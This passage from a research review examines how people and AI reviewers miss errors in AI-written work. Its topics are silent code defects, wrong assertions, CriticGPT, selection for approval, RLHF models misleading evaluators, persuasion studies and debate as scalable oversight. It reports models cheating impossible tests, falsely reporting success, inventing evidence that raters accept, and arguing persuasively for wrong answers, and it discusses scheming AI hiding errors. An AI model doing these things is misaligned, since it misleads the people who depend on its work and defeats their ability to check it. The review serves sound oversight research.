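People who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. The correlation is moderate (0.34), and the beginner and advanced groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Time was more strongly related to success. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must come from the extra work of repairing the defect and testing the repair. Spending longer on a task also did not make up for lacking the right test. Participants spent more time on average on the class timetable than on billing, yet they fixed the timetable once in twelve attempts and billing nine times.

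Participants also spent more of their time not typing in successful attempts (62%) than in misses (43%). They may have used the pauses to read and think, though the researchers could not observe this directly. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from misses.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs had done. The share of attempts that went beyond the required checks stayed at about 91%, but the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Learning that an approved program was wrong may have taught them where to look. Practice with the tasks could have had the same effect, and the experiment had no group without feedback for comparison.

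A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was, but they call the result suggestive, and the 11 cases came from only six people. They also found no overall difference between silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and those that came after it. That comparison is also weak evidence, because everybody had already seen a visible failure in the first round by the time they started the second.

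### What the visible failures add

The two conditions differed in too many ways for the gap between silent defects (39%) and visible ones (close to solved) to be a direct measure of the effect of visibility. Participants learned from the failed check that something was wrong, and from the comment what it was. They then had to fix it, because the rules did not let them hand over code that failed. Someone who would have ignored the warning in ordinary work could not do so here.

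The mistakes with visible failures were also cruder. The faulty billing program with a visible failure returned an empty result for valid charges, and the class timetable program returned nothing. Anyone who ran these programs once would have seen that they didn't work, even without a failed check. A cleaner experiment would plant the same mistake in both conditions, vary only the test result, and let people hand over the code whatever the result.

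A classroom study came closer to separating the effect of the failed test from that of the comment, though it had no silent defects for comparison. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) followed 917 students in a beginners' C programming course. The students asked an AI for code, and the system ran it against hidden tests and showed them any failure. If the code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. Nothing on the screen identified the bug or revealed that the system had planted it.

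Students more often edited the code themselves when the failure came from a planted bug, and more often rewrote the prompt when it came from a poor prompt. Their next attempt succeeded more often after a planted bug. So people can see from a failed test that they need to keep working, but how easily they succeed depends on how close the code already is to a correct solution. The study can't show how many bugs the students would have missed without the failed tests. The instructors had also warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes.

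### Wrong assertions in full view

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues removed the failed tests and comments and had people judge AI-written assertions just by reading them. The assertions were postconditions, lines of code that state what a function's result should look like. An assertion is incorrect if it stops the program with an error on at least one proper result.

The researchers paired each of 26 Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion. The programmers each judged ten assertions and were told to assume that the function itself worked. They accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

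Almost everyone can miss a wrong assertion. One example tests the function that returns the elements two lists share, which should be sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion compares that result with every value in the first list that also occurs in the second. This includes both 1s, so the assertion compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error even though the function's result is correct.

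The assertion includes a condition that a value must occur exactly once. This condition removes nothing, although it looks as if it would remove the repeats, because it counts occurrences in the function's result, where the repeats are already gone. As with the refunds, one well-chosen example reveals the mistake, and other examples pass.

Programmers who recognized an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about equally long. These times include no repair work, unlike those in the coding-agent study, so they are better evidence that finding a mistake takes longer than overlooking it. They don't show that requiring programmers to spend more time would help them find more mistakes.

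#### Explanations

Many tools add a plain-language explanation to generated code, which is supposed to make the code easier to check. The experiment tested this by showing each assertion either alone or with one of four kinds of comment. Exact comments matched the assertion. The others required more than the assertion did, left out one of its conditions, or did both.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments brought no significant gain. The odds of a right answer were about 42% lower with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones. People who read incomplete comments judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, although this difference may be chance. Their confidence still rose, from 3.99 to 4.25. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the harm from incomplete comments needs to be confirmed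 in a repeat study. The lack of benefit is harder to dismiss because the researchers had predicted a benefit before collecting the data.

#### How programmers reasoned

Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning on five of the functions. Their most reliable method seems to have been comparing the function's description with the assertion, condition by condition. On four of the five assertions that most people in the main experiment had judged correctly, all ten used this method at least once. It works well when a requirement is missing. For example, one programmer noticed straight away that an assertion never checked whether the numbers were integers.

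It works less well when each requirement seems to have a matching condition but one of those conditions is wrong, as with the shared elements. Examples that break the assertion would expose the wrong condition, but people mostly used such examples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgements.

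### How much reviewers find in ordinary programs

These results would be weak evidence about AI work if people missed just as many faults in code from other sources. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) provide a rough baseline in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, most of which came from public code collections or were translated by the researchers, and asked 29 professional developers to review them. Those who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems in a program.

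Half is better than the 39% of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding-agent study and about the same as the 49% of incorrect assertions that programmers identified. But the three figures measure different things. Around two thirds or more of the planted problems concerned documentation, structure or other maintenance issues, and only the rest made the program behave wrongly. The developers knew that their job was to find problems and only had to report them, while participants in the coding-agent study also had to fix them. These experiments show that experienced people miss many faults in both AI-written and human code, but not that AI-written code is harder to review than comparable human code.

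Tufano and colleagues also gave some developers a review written by ChatGPT to start from. That review covered 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers' final reviews covered a median of 50%, no more than those of developers working alone. Developers who started from the AI's review seem to have stopped searching the parts of the code it didn't mention. Between them, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone.

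In a third condition, the supplied review made the defects as visible as possible by naming every planted problem and nothing else, and the developers usually kept all of it. However, they only had to leave correct comments in place, so the result doesn't show whether they would have removed false ones. In the reviews that ChatGPT actually wrote, they kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 problems it listed, many of which independent developers considered minor.

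### AI critics for human reviewers

A better critic might make silent defects visible by finding the ones people miss. OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a model trained to comment on errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run the programs and spent about 50 minutes on each.

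Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They put gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

The critics also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone and contained fewer invented problems than reviews by the model alone. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. Tufano and colleagues saw a similar reluctance to look beyond the AI's list, which may make defects the AI misses harder to find.

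In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a first contractor had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some criticisms may also have persuaded contractors to lower ratings over problems that weren't serious.

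All research on natural bugs relies on bugs that someone has already found, so it always underrepresents the ones people miss. For example, one test set in the same study consisted of real ChatGPT errors that a contractor had already noticed, and people spotted these more easily than the planted ones.

AI review has since become routine at OpenAI. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, reported that the company's model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, though a reaction shows only whether a comment seemed useful. The model did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines, as one would expect if hidden information causes errors. Trębacz also named over-reliance by developers as a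 new risk. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in a post of the same title that the volume of AI-written code was quickly outgrowing what people can check thoroughly.

Recent AI reviewers still miss many silent defects. In the main part of their study, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes to Django, a widely used web framework. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every fix at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

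The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any model at any setting. Across all settings, the models accepted 59% of wrong fixes and rejected 9% of correct ones, which gives a *d′* of roughly 1.2 and a *c* of about −0.8. Like the programmers who judged assertions, they tended to accept.

The true performance may be somewhat better, because the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the 55 wrong fixes got wrong. Without those 32 cases, the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically clear. Two of the three researchers, including the lead author, work for a company that makes an AI review tool. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs that break a convention of a field such as insurance or aviation.

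### Visibility compared with complexity

In short programs, the complexity of the code has predicted little about how well people judge it, even though mistakes should be harder to find in longer and more intricate code. The incorrect assertions were more complex than the correct ones on only one of three measures, a count of the possible paths through the code, and that difference did not explain why people had trouble with them. The six tasks for the coding agent also differed widely in how many people succeeded, although each was a single function.

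The form of the code mattered more than the amount. Programmers had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it checked a value's type or contained a simple arithmetic equation. They did worse on "if this, then that" assertions, although this result was only borderline significant. Kaufman and colleagues tried many features after seeing the data, so these results are hypotheses for a new study to test.

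Length does seem to matter over a wider range. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers were least successful with the two longest projects, a stopwatch and a set of text utilities, which ran from about 260 to 530 lines. The odds of finding a planted problem in the text utilities were about an eighth of those in a maze generator of 75 to 164 lines. Only the result for the text utilities was statistically significant, and with six projects, something other than length could explain it. Neither the type or severity of the problem nor the developer's years of experience made a significant difference.

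Visibility has stronger support. People readily identified failures that came with an explanation, nearly always recognised a defect once they had produced evidence of it, and kept almost every correct comment that somebody else supplied. Each of these comparisons has confounds, but all of them favour visibility, and the differences are large. No experiment here varied both visibility and complexity. One could do so by planting the same defects in short and long programs and giving half of the reviewers a failing test.

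Even clear evidence that people catch visible defects more often than silent ones would be of limited use for prediction. A defect counts as visible when a test or another reviewer has already caught it, so it is hardly surprising that people catch it too. And nobody can label a defect as silent before knowing that it exists.

Before a review starts, a team could list the requirements that the tests leave out. It could then check whether the defects reviewers miss cluster in those requirements. For the billing program, the list would have included refunds. Which requirements go untested is a property of the task and its tests, and none of the five properties covers it. Partial observability comes closest, but it doesn't fit because the reviewers could see the faulty line.

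## Work optimised to win approval

A silent defect may survive review because the tests happened not to cover it, or because of selection. When developers or users keep the outputs that people rate highly and discard the rest, they remove the obvious mistakes first, and most of the mistakes that remain are ones people miss.

### Choosing the best-rated of several answers

Suppose each answer an AI writes has a 60% chance of being right, a 30% chance of containing an obvious error and a 10% chance of containing a subtle one. The evaluator spots every obvious error but can't tell an answer with a subtle error from a right one. If the AI writes one answer per question, the evaluator accepts 10 of every 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%.

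Now suppose the AI writes four answers to each question, and the evaluator keeps the one that looks best, choosing at random when several look equally good. All four contain an obvious error only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Otherwise, the evaluator picks a right answer six times out of seven and a subtly wrong one the rest of the time. The final answer is right 85% of the time, much more often than before. But nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so the false acceptance rate has risen from 25% to 95%, even though the evaluator's ability to spot each kind of error hasn't changed.

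The outcome is worse if subtle errors look better than right answers, perhaps because an invented statistic sounds more authoritative than a correct answer qualified with "probably". The evaluator then picks a subtle error whenever the options include one.

| Answers per question | Right, if subtle errors look equally good | Subtly wrong, if they look equally good | Right, if subtle errors look better | Subtly wrong, if they look better |
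|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 13% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 16 | 86% | 14% | 19% | 81% |

If subtle errors look better, light selection still helps, but heavy selection does great damage. With sixteen answers to choose from, the evaluator approves almost everything, and four in five of the approved answers are wrong.

RLHF adjusts a model instead of picking from a list, but it has a similar effect. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out that training can systematically favour the responses a reward model overvalues, which amplifies the reward model's errors instead of averaging them out. This is called deceptive inflation when evaluators overrate work because they see only part of it. The example above doesn't depend on hidden information, because evaluators can miss a subtle error even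 when they see all of the work.

Adversarial pressure to win approval should mainly cause false acceptances. This is a more specific prediction than partial observability gives, because hidden information can cause errors in either direction.

### Where the pressure comes from

The pressure to win approval can come from training on people's ratings, from an instruction to persuade, or from an AI that has aims of its own and needs approval to pursue them.

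*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented references as an example of pressure from training. Raters like an answer that looks well sourced, but they can't tell whether it is without looking up the references. Doing so takes a lot of work, so the usual rating process leaves it out.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They expect the mistakes in such research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers also write to win approval, but the authors think training optimises AI work for it more strongly. They cite developers' tests with coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can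 still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to become harder as the tasks do. (They also expect errors unlike any a human would make, which is a separate problem.)

A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. It could choose which errors to hide and when, whereas training on ratings only leaves in the errors that raters overlooked. The experiments on human evaluators mainly concern training and instructions, so they provide little evidence about how well people would check a scheming AI's work.

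### The founding experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model's work harder to judge. They further trained two small language models with RLHF or a close imitation of it, and had people evaluate outputs from before and after this training.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. An answer counted as correct if it matched the verdict of three to five people who had answered without a time limit. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each exercise had 34 tests on average, and a program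 counted as correct if it passed all of them.

The researchers recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had hired more people but dismissed those who did badly in a trial round, including people who blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced the output.

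Training used three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and another predicted the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its exercise.

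| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | False acceptance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' outputs, although the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain why those rates rose.

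Lower effort doesn't explain why evaluators made more errors on the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained.

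The evaluators had the whole passage, but three minutes was too short to read its 3,700 words carefully. The time limit probably explains much of why they accepted over 40% of wrong answers even before training. It doesn't by itself explain the increase after training, since the limit stayed the same.

#### What the training changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and its argument might switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The trained version's arguments supported a single answer throughout, and its invented quotations and figures were more plausible. Evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers with complete confidence.

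The selection effect is clearest in the programs. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which training had taught the model to pass.

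The researchers also trained the models on correctness, for example by rewarding a program only if it passed every test. The models gave more correct answers, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the larger rise came mainly from a reward that missed the same errors as the evaluators, and that further training alone would not have had the same effect.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when triggered, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models. A safeguard tested on deliberate deception may therefore fail on errors that come from training for approval. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that this result shows only that the detector didn't transfer to the new case. The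 models might still contain some internal sign of the errors.

### Does the set-up exaggerate the effect?

The results of the two easy tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The tests were therefore a reasonable substitute for the approval of these evaluators, who had ten minutes to check each program. They poorly represent training in which a developer runs thorough tests. The comparison with training that rewarded correctness suggests that the effect would be much smaller in that case.

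The models had only about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), very few by current standards. A stronger model can win more approval by being right, but it can also argue better when it is wrong, so it isn't clear whether using larger models would strengthen or weaken the result.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection. They examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model received the passage, so both could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model in that position can hardly learn to be right, so the main thing it can learn is to sound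 convincing. In the critics' reruns, the trained model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or its prompting, as well as on the missing text.

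Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups, and they did not have people evaluate the new outputs. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

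The same post includes a reply from the original authors. They say that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The critics object that the paper never mentioned this choice. The omission matters because the paper presents its training as standard practice, and many readers have cited it as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does.

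The critique weakens that claim far more than it weakens the findings about evaluators. Human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, regardless of why those models had learned to sound convincing. How often ordinary training produces such models remains uncertain. The repaired version suggests that the danger is greatest when an AI can't find the right answer or isn't rewarded for finding it. The cheating on impossible coding tasks fits that explanation.

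*RLHS* (2025) supports the general concern in a different setting, with human participants. People asked a shopping chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction before and after learning how the purchase turned out. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the other on ratings given in light of simulated outcomes. People were marginally more satisfied with the first chatbot when they made their decision, but their satisfaction dropped sharply once they learned the outcome. They couldn't see that outcome when they gave their first rating, so the result reflects both pressure for approval and hidden information. Satisfaction is also only a rough guide to whether people judged the chatbot's advice correctly.

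### Honest and misleading explanations

Experiments that instruct an AI to argue for a given answer avoid the dispute about training because the researchers control the pressure directly. The researchers can also compare arguments for right answers with arguments for wrong ones.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. The verdict was either honest or deceptive, and half of the participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Deceptive verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

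Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference may arise because honest explanations have less to change if people's first ratings already lean towards the truth. The title of the peer-reviewed version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), repeats the finding, but MIT Media Lab's project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose title calls deceptive systems "just as convincing as honest" ones.

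People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected against deceptive explanations. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less effective when they didn't logically support the AI's verdict. The ground truth is wrong in one of the paper's examples, which classifies as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and as deceptive the correct explanation that the box is bright orange.

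*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measures error more directly, with a quiz. The researchers paid people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They told quiz takers only that the advice might or might not be helpful.

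| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right option | When the persuader argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude's misleading arguments lowered that by about 15 percentage points, and its honest ones raised it by about 12. In signal detection terms, Claude hardly changed people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′* was about 1.1 with and without it), but it made them more willing to accept the suggested answer (*c* moved from 0 to about −0.4). These figures come from pooled averages, but they match the prediction that pressure mainly causes false acceptances.

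Quiz takers became somewhat better at resisting Claude's wrong answers, with agreement falling by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Their agreement with its right answers did not clearly fall. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they agreed with Claude less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Evaluators can thus learn from an AI's bad arguments when they discover them, but they will discover fewer in the most convincing work.

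*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found that several recent models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when arguing for them. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. However, arguments against conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief, and telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote them. The experiments show that an AI often loses little persuasive power when it is wrong, though they don't establish that misleading arguments persuade better than honest ones. An evaluator therefore can't treat a convincing explanation as strong evidence that the work is right.

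### Persuasion without a right answer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, in which AI models and skilled human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions or get them to donate to charity. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI changed views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by over three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

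These persuasion results can't be converted into a false acceptance rate, because changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily cause an error. A policy question has no agreed right answer, so a person who moves ten points towards a proposal may have been misled or may have learned something. The same is true of someone who is persuaded to donate. For the same reason, the results don't show that people would misjudge a program or a summary by the same AI.

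Listeners' sense that a persuader, whether AI or human, had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A long AI report may likewise win a reviewer's approval by containing more claims than anyone will check. Shorter reports might therefore help, though Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and did not test this on reviewers. Debate is a different remedy, in which an opposing advocate points out what the first one got wrong.

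When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help somebody who approves work, because the approval usually takes effect at once.

### Labelling tasks for pressure

Training on ratings is so common that adversarial pressure, read broadly, applies to almost all work by language models, so it doesn't help predict which work people will misjudge. The experiments suggest a narrower label based on whether the people or tests that scored the AI in training could distinguish right work from wrong on this kind of task. Thorough tests can often distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but raters who never open the cited papers can't tell a real reference from an invented one. A developer could label tasks this way in advance, but a customer would usually have to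 guess because they don't know how the developer scored the model.

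## Debate: what judges gain from hearing both sides

A persuasive AI can win approval for a wrong answer partly because nobody contradicts it. Debate addresses this by having two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or another AI, who picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It belongs to research on scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the search for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

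Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong in half the cases. Consultancy deliberately exaggerates the pressure that training for approval creates, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer as hard as a right one.

### How the two procedures work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran both procedures with human judges. Each question concerned a science-fiction story of about 27,700 characters and came with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. A debate went as follows:

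1. The judge reads the question and both answers and states how likely each is to be right.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge receives both together.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops, and the judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could pick misleading passages but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real. In consultancy, one expert argued for a randomly chosen answer, taking turns with the judge, and had twice the space.

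Judges tried to maximise a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% without continuing scores −1, one who gives the right answer 80% after continuing twice scores −0.42, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 or lower. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

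In ordinary use, hidden information and adversarial pressure tend to occur together, since an AI that has read more than the evaluator has usually also been trained to please people. Debate experiments can separate the two, but only partly. Researchers control hidden information by giving the judge the source text or withholding it, and they control pressure by choosing how many advocates the judge hears and how persuasive they are. But a second advocate also adds information, because the judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge with a single advocate, a setup called consultancy, hears it only half the time.

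### Human debaters

Early experiments on reading questions found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had people who knew a passage write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full passage answered no more accurately with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which made no difference.

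Michael and colleagues used longer exchanges and more experienced debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so hearing the second side did not improve their accuracy.

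The gap between human consultants and GPT-4 came largely from how well they argued for wrong answers. Human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer, compared with 13% for GPT-4. When arguing for the right answer, GPT-4 convinced the judge 74% of the time, and the overall figures imply about 88% for human consultants. Judges leaned towards accepting human consultants' claims (signal detection criterion *c* of about −0.5) and towards rejecting GPT-4's (about +0.2). The researchers suspect that judges could spot GPT-4's clumsy lies but always had some doubt when it was honest.

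A judge in a debate can't be biased towards accepting answers in this way, because accepting one side's answer means rejecting the other's. But removing this bias explains little of the benefit. If judges of human consultants had lost the bias but kept the same *d′* of about 1.4, their accuracy would have risen only from 74% to about 76%. Reaching the 84% seen in debates takes a *d′* of about 2.0, so debate must also have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

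Debate judges managed this while seeing less of the story, an average of 3.5% of the text in human debates, compared with 5.8% in human consultancies. Who chose the quotations apparently mattered more, since an opponent can show the judge evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 debates they got wrong, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 9 the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made (one debate could have several faults).

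The comparison has a practical weakness. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed over those months. The judges also learned the right answer after every session, so later sessions had more experienced judges.

### AI debaters and the effect of persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) kept the story hidden from the judges but had AI models do all the arguing. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. In the experiment with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model chose the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial phase, and collected 953 verdicts in the final test.

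| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could question the AIs (*p* = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges more accurate in debates, which surprised the researchers, since judges could have steered the debaters towards whatever they were unsure about.

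Khan and colleagues then varied persuasiveness, using AI judges. They changed how many versions of an argument the model wrote before a selector, which hadn't read the story either, picked the most convincing one. This is the same kind of selection that fills approved work with subtle errors when nobody argues back. To compare debaters they used Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

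*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Each model received one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Ratings were higher for arguing the right answer, and the lead grew as models became more persuasive overall, so the AI judge became more accurate as debaters improved. In consultancy, by contrast, selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones, and accuracy fell. The researchers think this is because models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

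So the same pressure can help or harm AI judges, depending on whether someone argues the other side. The main human results come from one strong setting, the best of 16 arguments, so they don't show whether people respond to changes in pressure the same way.

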